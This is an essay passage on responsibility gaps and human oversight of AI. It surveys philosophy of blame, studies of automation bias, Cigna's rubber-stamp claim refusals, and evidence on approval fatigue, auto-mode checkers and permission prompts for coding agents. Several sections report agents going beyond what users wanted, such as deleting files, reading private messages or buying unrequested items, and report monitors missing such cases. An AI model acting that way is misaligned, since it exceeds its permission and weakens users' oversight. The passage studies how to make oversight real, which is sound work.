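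Danaher (2022) recounts in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might choose the wrong targets, its commander did not order this attack, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines in general, and wanted morality and law to adapt.

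Matthias's argument is slightly dated because it emphasised machines that keep learning while people use them, whereas the parameters of today's language models are generally fixed before release. Their makers still cannot predict everything they will do, so the argument now depends more on unpredictability than on learning. That makes it easier to challenge, because people are often responsible for unpredictable things, such as dogs and fireworks.

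Matthias also rejected having an expert check every result, because machines such as his cancer-detection system were meant for places without an expert. Many AI systems now have a person checking them. That person fills the responsibility gap only if they have the control and foresight that the maker lacks.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to install the lift. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings, but treats this as a different point. He also says that statistics don't help, because even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, a particular lift could still make errors.

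He seems too quick to dismiss the statistic. A building's owner needs it to decide whether occasional long waits are acceptable. If a hospital knows the figure and still installs the lift beside its operating theatres, we can criticise that choice because the hospital could foresee that some patients would be left waiting, even if it could not foresee which ones.

Ezio Di Nucci goes further, arguing that people cannot get rid of any responsibility by delegating to a machine. In Danaher's version of his example, hospital managers can divide a budget between treatments themselves or let a machine do it. On Di Nucci's view, if they would be responsible for a bad result in the first case, they would also be responsible in the second. Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for choosing to delegate, but not that this makes them responsible for everything that follows. Similarly, two parties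 to a dispute may be right to appoint an arbitrator who then makes a bad ruling.

The answer probably depends on why the machine produced the result. If it cuts spending on dialysis because the managers told it to minimise the cost per patient, the cut is close to something they chose. If it makes the same cut because of a rare data error that no reasonable test would have found, the managers took a risk, possibly a sensible one, and were unlucky. The reply therefore works well for reckless or thoughtless deployment, which may account for much of the harm in practice, but it does not address harm that careful people cause.

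### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be responsible even when they were careful. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, we would think he had behaved appallingly. He owes them an account of what happened, some assurance that he was being careful, and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

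Under what Kiener calls "strict moral answerability", you are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if you did everything the duty required. The argument relies on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when you fail to act on it. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who has hit a child had a reason not to, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

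Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof, and other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On this view, the driver is not answerable, because he has no reason to drive differently in future.

If Kiener is right, there is an "abundance" of responsible people when AI causes harm. He imagines that Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because somebody else's contribution is no excuse. The same goes for any testers, designers and regulators who contributed, although those who contributed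 less may have a weaker duty to explain themselves.

Kiener, who sees an abundance of responsibility, and Matthias, who sees a gap, disagree less than those terms suggest. Matthias counts a person as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or if they are a fair target for reactions such as resentment. Kiener gives good reasons to think that several people owe the victims of a crash an explanation. But few of those people deserve resentment, so anyone looking for a person to blame still faces a gap. A family that received a dozen letters of explanation from people who had all done their jobs properly might reasonably feel that everyone was evading them. Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is hard to deal with in practice.

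*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether certain people could take responsibility for an AI system through a speech act, as a promise creates an obligation. A hospital's chief executive might announce, before any harm occurs, that she will answer for whatever a new diagnostic system does. Patients would then know whom to approach. But it is less clear that she could make herself blameworthy by saying so, and her announcement would be worth little if she never had to explain anything or resign.

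Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that people in this debate often talk past each other because they do not state their metaphysical assumptions. For example, the chief executive's announcement might create responsibility if responsibility consists partly in how people hold each other to account, but not if it is a fact that exists before anyone blames anyone.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher questions whether we should always try to fill the responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, meaning that a person has conflicting obligations and must fail one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty, and the family of the patient she didn't save may blame her.

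People sometimes delegate tragic choices, but this usually moves the distress to someone else. Social media companies, for example, pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that the rest of us do not have to. Today's machines do not suffer in this way. Danaher therefore thinks that delegating some tragic choices to machines can cause less distress, but only if we do not then look for somebody to blame.

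Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing obligations into account. He also considers the objection that companies could use machines to disguise their own decisions. Facebook, for example, blamed the complexity of its recommendation system after it had helped advertisers place antisemitic adverts. Danaher replies that nothing of value is lost if nobody should have been responsible for the choice, though he admits that some people will dishonestly call an ordinary choice tragic.

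This admission weakens Danaher's argument more than he suggests, because the organisations describing a choice will often be the ones that would benefit from calling it tragic. He thinks many decisions about scarce resources involve tragic choices, and a bank could say that about its loans. Someone also has to decide how a medical system should weigh a patient's age against other considerations. A hospital that buys the system may therefore only have moved the tragic choice to an earlier meeting, where it is easier to bear because no patient is present. The deletion of the museum's photographs involved no tragic choice, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap there.

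### What kind of control responsibility requires

The gap argument depends on what counts as enough control. Matthias took his notion of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the example of Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right because she wants to go that way. Her instructor is happy with this, but would have forced the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else.

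Sally could not have made the car go another way, so she lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control. But she does steer it to the right, in the normal way and for her own reasons. They call this guidance control and think it is enough for moral responsibility. It requires that the process leading to the action be the person's own, which rules out hypnosis, for example. The process must also be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that the person would fairly consistently recognise reasons to act differently, including some moral ones, and would act on such a reason in at least some circumstances.

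Sally could at least have tried to turn left, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which the person could not even have decided differently. In the version Kiener describes, a neuroscientist is ready to interfere with someone's brain at the slightest sign that they will not perform a certain act. The person performs it for their own reasons, so the neuroscientist does nothing. If the act was a theft, it seems right to blame the thief, who acted exactly as they would have without the neuroscientist.

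Critics ask how the neuroscientist knows when to interfere. If an early sign guarantees what the person will decide, the example seems to assume that their decisions are determined in advance, which is part of what philosophers dispute. If the sign does not guarantee it, the person might still decide differently. The driving lesson avoids this problem and is closer to how people share control with machines. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because she dislikes his accent, unaware that the bank's software would have blocked the loan anyway. She had no power to get him the loan, but she is still to blame for refusing it out of prejudice.

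People usually blame a supervisor for failing to do something, and being unable to change the outcome matters more for omissions than for actions. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza think he is to blame for not trying, but not responsible for failing to save the child.

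A supervisor who plays a game on her phone while a machine malfunctions deserves criticism for not watching. But if somebody has disconnected the stop button without her knowledge, she is not responsible for failing to stop the machine. If the button works and she would have seen the fault by looking up, she is responsible for that failure too. The case is harder when a supervisor is watching and has a working button but cannot see the fault.

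### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted the idea of guidance control to machines and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which are summarised in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). The tracking condition requires that the system would behave differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

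Neither condition requires anyone to be watching. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand tracks our reason for not crushing hands, even if the building is otherwise empty. However, a system can respond well to small, immediate reasons and badly to larger ones. Baum and colleagues describe an AI agent that manages a senior researcher's appointments. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but by the end of the week it has turned away mostly students. The agent has failed to track that she considers mentoring students one of her main duties.

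Suppose software controls how much chlorine a waterworks adds to the supply, and a supervisor sits beside a stop button all night. A sensor sticks at a normal reading, so the software keeps adding chlorine until the water is dangerous. The supervisor's screen shows the same false reading. She would press the button if she knew, but she has no way to find out.

The tracking condition fails here because the software would have added the same amount whether or not the water was safe to drink. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The supervisor can decide and intervene, but she lacks the accurate information she needs to do either at the right time.

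The supervisor doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, if nobody told her that a stuck sensor looks the same as a working one. But an engineer may have known this when connecting the screen to a single sensor, or a manager may have known and decided that a second sensor was too expensive. If that person also understood that others could reasonably blame them for the result, they satisfy the condition, and there is no responsibility gap even though nobody controlled the chlorine that night. If the manager had bought the second sensor and trained the supervisor to compare the two readings, the supervisor would have had much more control and more responsibility.

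Baum and colleagues discuss Herman Veluwenkamp's objection that the tracking condition leaves unclear whose reasons count. If anything that would make the world better is a reason for everyone, a system that tracks such reasons is not tracking any particular person's, so we can't use tracking to determine who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons should come from a person's role, such as the researcher's duty to her students. This works well for a personal assistant but is less helpful for a robotaxi, because the passenger, the operator and pedestrians all have roles, and their reasons conflict.

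Even if we know whose reasons count, those reasons may not determine what the system should do. The doctor with two patients has strong reasons to save each of them. One system might save the older patient and another the younger, even if both responded to every relevant reason. Baum and colleagues accept that careful, reasonable people would give different instructions to similar systems. Tracking would still rule out many choices, such as treating whichever patient had donated more to the hospital. But when several options remain, someone has to choose between them or decide how to choose, perhaps by drawing lots. Tracking therefore seems to be only part of meaningful control.

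### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over a technology but absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its owners. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Danaher cites her work as a warning that we may hurry to fill a responsibility gap by blaming whoever is closest.

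One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, but they took more than two hours to do so. Meanwhile they reduced the emergency cooling, because another instrument suggested that there was too much water. A presidential commission criticised the operators' actions, but also their training, their instructions and the design of the control room.

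The operators were in much the same position as the supervisor at the waterworks, except that they had other clues, including high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve. They attributed those temperatures to a leak they already knew about. So it would be an exaggeration to say either that they could not have discovered the fault or that they were simply careless.

A person is not a moral crumple zone merely because their employer was also at fault. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising the Uber test car in Arizona, is a doubtful example because she could have watched the road. It may have been unfair to charge only her, but mainly because prosecutors treated Uber too leniently. By contrast, it would be unfair to blame the waterworks supervisor at all.

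### Whom people blame

If moral crumple zones are common, people who hear about a crash should tend to blame the human more than the machine. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) tested this in five studies in the United States, using imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other was a backup, and either could be a person or the car itself. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death.

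In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the backup in these stories, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating, and being human made no reliable difference.

In other stories, the main driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants in every study blamed the human more than the machine in these cases. They also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a person. In the second study, the blame score for the car or its manufacturer was 75.6 when the car drove alone, 59.5 when a human was the backup and 48.5 when a human was the main driver.

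| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of a fatal crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description of a fatal crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

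The fifth study deserves the most attention because it was the only one with a nationally representative sample. The difference it found was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only 2.6 points out of 100. Awad, Levine and their colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary, but such a small difference is weak support for that prediction. Jurors also hear days of evidence, and the jury in *Benavides* imposed heavy punitive damages on Tesla even though it put most of the responsibility on the driver.

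Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger difference. Their 250 participants each read about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then suddenly signalled for the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. The statistical model estimated the driver's responsibility at about 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's.

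Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less for it or shift the blame to the manufacturer. This was partly reasonable, because a driver who chooses to read the news can hardly use the resulting inattention as an excuse, just as a drunk driver can't plead slow reactions. But participants blamed drivers about as much when their minds had wandered, which looks much more like a moral crumple zone because mind-wandering is hard to prevent during long periods of supervision.

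Other studies have found something different. Researchers led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver (Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*). *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Blaming one agent more also led people to blame the other less. The humans and machines in these three studies acted independently, so the results may not apply when a person is supposed to supervise the machine.

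People therefore do not always blame the human. They often do when a driver was supposed to supervise the car and both failed, but the size of the effect varies greatly between studies. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) may explain why people blame even those who could not intervene at all. It found that people hold the users of driverless cars responsible because they expect them to foresee the possible consequences, not because they think these users have more control over the driving. This resembles the philosophical reply that someone chose to use the machine. The argument is stronger against a company that has tested thousands of cars than against a passenger who ordered a taxi.

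### Where moral and legal answers part

The law often makes someone pay who has done nothing wrong, such as the courier company whose driver reversed into a parked car, or the keeper of a vehicle in Germany. Such rules can be fair even if nobody deserves blame, because a business that profits from driving can usually bear the cost of accidents better than the people its drivers hit. Strict liability differs from the moral responsibility that Kiener attributes to the lorry driver. The company is strictly liable even if it can show that it took care, whereas most of what the driver owes the parents is evidence that he took care, which also shows that he does not deserve blame.

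People can also deserve blame without being liable. If an official signs 200 letters without reading them and every letter happens to be correct, nobody has suffered a loss, so nobody can sue for negligence, but the official has still behaved badly. The same is true of a remote worker who carelessly tells a robotaxi to pass a school bus when no child happens to be crossing.

Law and morality also divide responsibility differently. A civil jury assigns each party a percentage, and the percentages have to add up to 100 because the victim should be compensated only once. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, denies that moral responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among people. If two managers each approve a dangerous system without reading the safety report, neither is less blameworthy because the other did the same. A company that adds a human supervisor might therefore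 reduce its share of the damages after an accident, while the people who designed the system would be just as much to blame as before.

Legal liability can discourage people from answering for what they did. A driver who fears a lawsuit may follow his insurer's advice and say nothing to the victim's family. English law tries to limit this problem through the Compensation Act 2006, under which an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. This makes it safer for a company to say it is sorry, but not necessarily to explain how its system failed, and victims may want that explanation most.

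## Nominal control: what studies of human reviewers show

A person has only nominal control when they are formally in charge but lack something they need to change the outcome. The supervisor at the waterworks lacked information. Other people lack time, skill or authority. Some people, such as a claims handler whose bonus depends on how many files he closes, have all four but no reason to disagree.

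Such people can easily become moral crumple zones, so it matters how many reviewers are in this position. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the EU AI Act requires those who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. An employer could document all three without ever finding out whether the overseers catch mistakes.

### How to measure a reviewer

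An auditor can check which documents a reviewer opened and test the reviewer's skill on old cases without the software's answers. Authority and motive are harder to measure, but it would help to know what happened to the last few employees who overruled the system.

To estimate the average time spent on each case, the auditor can divide the hours worked by the number of cases. A very short review is more informative than a long one, because nobody reads a ten-page file in two seconds, but a reviewer may keep it open for ten minutes without reading it.

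The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that the reviewer rejects. It is easy to calculate, but a low rate does not by itself show how well the reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 10, so her override rate is 1%. A reviewer who rejects 10 at random has the same rate but catches, on average, only 0.1 mistakes. A third reviewer never rejects anything and so catches none, yet his rate is only one percentage point lower. For the same reason, the fact that banks nearly always followed SCHUFA's scores does not by itself show how well they reviewed them.

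A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 30 out of 50, she probably misses a lot of real errors too. The auditor also has to count how many correct recommendations she rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The results can be misleading if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, or if reviewers know about the test and concentrate harder than usual.

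In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors, which they call "canaries", and tracking each reviewer's behavior over time. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and a reviewer who does not ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior just to score well on the measures. For example, a reviewer whose time is tracked could leave a file open without reading it.

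Walter (2023) drew a stricter conclusion while the AI Act was still a proposal. He wanted tests of whether human oversight prevents harm, and argued that nobody should rely on it where it fails those tests. That seems right, although a failed test does not show that the system would be safe without a reviewer.

### Automation bias in early experiments

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

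In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpits began using the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch a set of gauges during a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right.

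The students with the aid missed events that it had failed to announce, and they followed its instructions when the gauges contradicted them. Students without the aid did better at monitoring, which suggests that the aid itself made people less watchful and that the difficulty of watching gauges does not fully explain the errors.

These results are old and come from students working with dials. The students did not have the years of job experience that many reviewers have. A modern system may also give reasons for its advice, which could help a reviewer notice a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive.

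### Recruiters and bankers who ignored the AI

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding numbers and then played a game in which they could repay or keep money someone had lent them. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with details such as gender, nationality, education and an interview score.

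The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 chose without help. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender had affected the AI's grade.

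The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still showed a preference based on nationality. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias. They found "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

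These professionals ignored much of the AI's advice and still ended up discriminating as the AI did. Even advice that changes only five choices in every hundred can noticeably change who gets hired if the changes are always in the same direction. So a high override rate does not prove that a reviewer is effective either, though a manager who saw these professionals reject nearly half of the AI's clearest recommendations might have thought them independent.

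The professionals had information and were free to overrule the AI, but they probably lacked a reason to use that power against discrimination, since the experiment paid them for picking productive applicants, not for fairness. In later interviews and workshops, 13 participants discussed how they make decisions at work. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

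The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight "alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports this for reviewers with an ordinary commercial goal, but it did not test people whose job was to look for discrimination. Its use of adding up numbers to stand in for a job also represents most jobs poorly. The professionals received no feedback on their choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have improved with practice.

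### Three hundred thousand refusals in 100 hours

An experiment can show what changed a reviewer's choices, but not how companies organise reviews when no researcher is watching. Leaked records sometimes show this. ProPublica (2023), working with The Capitol Forum, examined internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers.

Many states require an insurance company's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If they did not match, the system marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a company doctor. According to former employees, the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

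Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, they would have needed 50,000 hours. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second each.

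Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that patients had already been treated by the time of the review, so a rejection affected only payment. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued the company in California later that year, alleging that it had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

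Cigna's doctors had medical training, and the rules gave them the power to decide. But they had neither the patient's file nor time to read it, so they could learn little about the patient.

Most of the refusals may have been correct despite the 1.2-second average. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If it did so accurately, the doctors' signatures would have added nothing to that accuracy. A lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that the refusals were correct, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

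Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one patient who did appeal. Dopke had signed the refusal to cover his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record, saw that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, but it suggests that a reviewer needs independence as well as the patient's records, since the second Cigna doctor apparently had those too.

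### What agents ask people to approve

Cigna's doctors were approving only one kind of decision, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve a file deletion, a software installation and a message to a customer within a few minutes, while also doing their own work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. A good supervisor has to stay alert, understand what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to spot an unusual mistake. But agents produce more text than anyone can follow, interrupt people with repetitive requests and take over the tasks that kept people's skills fresh. They add that developers may make this worse by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train new models. Approvals from a tired user who approves everything would then train the next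 model to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment. Its evidence is strongest on attention, where it draws on decades of work on automation. It also describes experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. The evidence for lasting damage to people's abilities is thinner. For example, the paper cites early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent.

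They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it, and people haven't been using these tools for long.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

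Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to request users' approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The company attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

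Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic compares this rate with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject, which shows that they don't approve everything they see. But the comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a safe plan because it is clumsy.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

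Anthropic ran an experiment to find out what people miss when they review permission requests. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

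| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the automatic check. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone. Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

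Fatigue is the obvious explanation for that decline, but testers who click through requests quickly also see more of them, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their work. Anthropic was testing a product it wanted customers to use, and it announced the results along with its decision to make auto mode the default.

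Anthropic's earlier article was more cautious. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviewed every action carefully. The experiment shows that few of its testers reviewed that carefully, but it does not show that nobody could.

Other companies have noticed the same problem. Gomes and McPeak, introducing a similar automatic check for the coding tool Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to an American government consultation. These companies all benefit if customers let agents work with fewer interruptions, so evidence from elsewhere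 is useful.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without asking. In 31, the approval request lacked information the user needed, so at least six reports must have involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code that file contains. Even an attentive user could not have judged such a request without opening the file.

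A collection of incident reports can't show how often review works, because nobody files a report when they refuse a bad command and carry on. It does show that inattention is only part of the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. So developers should be slow to conclude that someone who has approved 50 deletions wants the agent to stop asking about them.

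### When reviewers do catch mistakes

People did much better in an experiment with plainer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

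Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly not approving at random. They were also more careful about some actions than others. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. It is not clear why they were more lenient. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups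 may have differed in other ways.

Participants reported a strong sense of control whichever method they used, including the group that blocked least. An organisation therefore can't tell whether its reviewers have real control by asking them how much control they feel.

Yan's participants may have caught so much more than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. Yan described each action in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most. Some participants may also have disagreed with Yan about what counted as excessive, because a traveller might be happy for an assistant to add $12 of insurance.

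It also matters whether the reviewer is better than the system at the task. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer is therefore most likely to help when she knows something the system doesn't, such as that a customer phoned yesterday to explain a late payment. As systems improve, people will have that advantage on fewer tasks, and checking everything will be a poor use of their time.

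### Approving less and interrupting more

Some people who rarely refuse a request may still be supervising well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

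Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and many good managers supervise competent employees the same way. The Decoder was more skeptical, stressing that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often.

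Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. Each turn would then offer more opportunities to interrupt, so the rate per minute may not have risen. People who dislike the product or have a bad accident with it may stop using it long before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). This suggests that they were mostly trying to get the work done properly rather than watching for danger.

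The same article reports that 73% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface appeared to involve a human in some way. Because that figure covers anyone who was present, it would include a Cigna doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds.

Studies of professional programmers give a more favourable picture. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 observed work sessions and survey answers from 99 developers with at least three years' experience. The developers planned the agent's work, gave it only a few tasks at a time and kept it away from the most important parts of their programs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers begin supervising when they configure an agent and plan its work, long before it asks for permission. Counting only the approvals developers give would therefore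 miss most of their supervision.

However, people tend to be more careful when a researcher is watching, and they may overstate how careful they are when answering a survey. The 2025 study also predates agents that can finish a day's work by themselves, which are harder to follow step by step. Neither study measured how many mistakes the developers missed.

A programmer can also be careful about the code an agent writes but careless about what the agent does while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which surveyed 203 developers, points out that much of their care concerns the code and asks whether it extends to the agent's actions. The difference matters because a programmer can read bad code the next morning and throw it away, but by then it is too late to stop the agent from deleting the customer database.

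## Designing human control over AI agents that is more than nominal

If a programmer's agent can delete a database overnight, somebody has to arrange the work so that she sees the planned deletion beforehand, understands what it will remove and can refuse it. More diligence the next morning would come too late to help. Cigna's doctors and the waterworks supervisor also each lacked something that their organisation could have provided.

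### Before the step that counts

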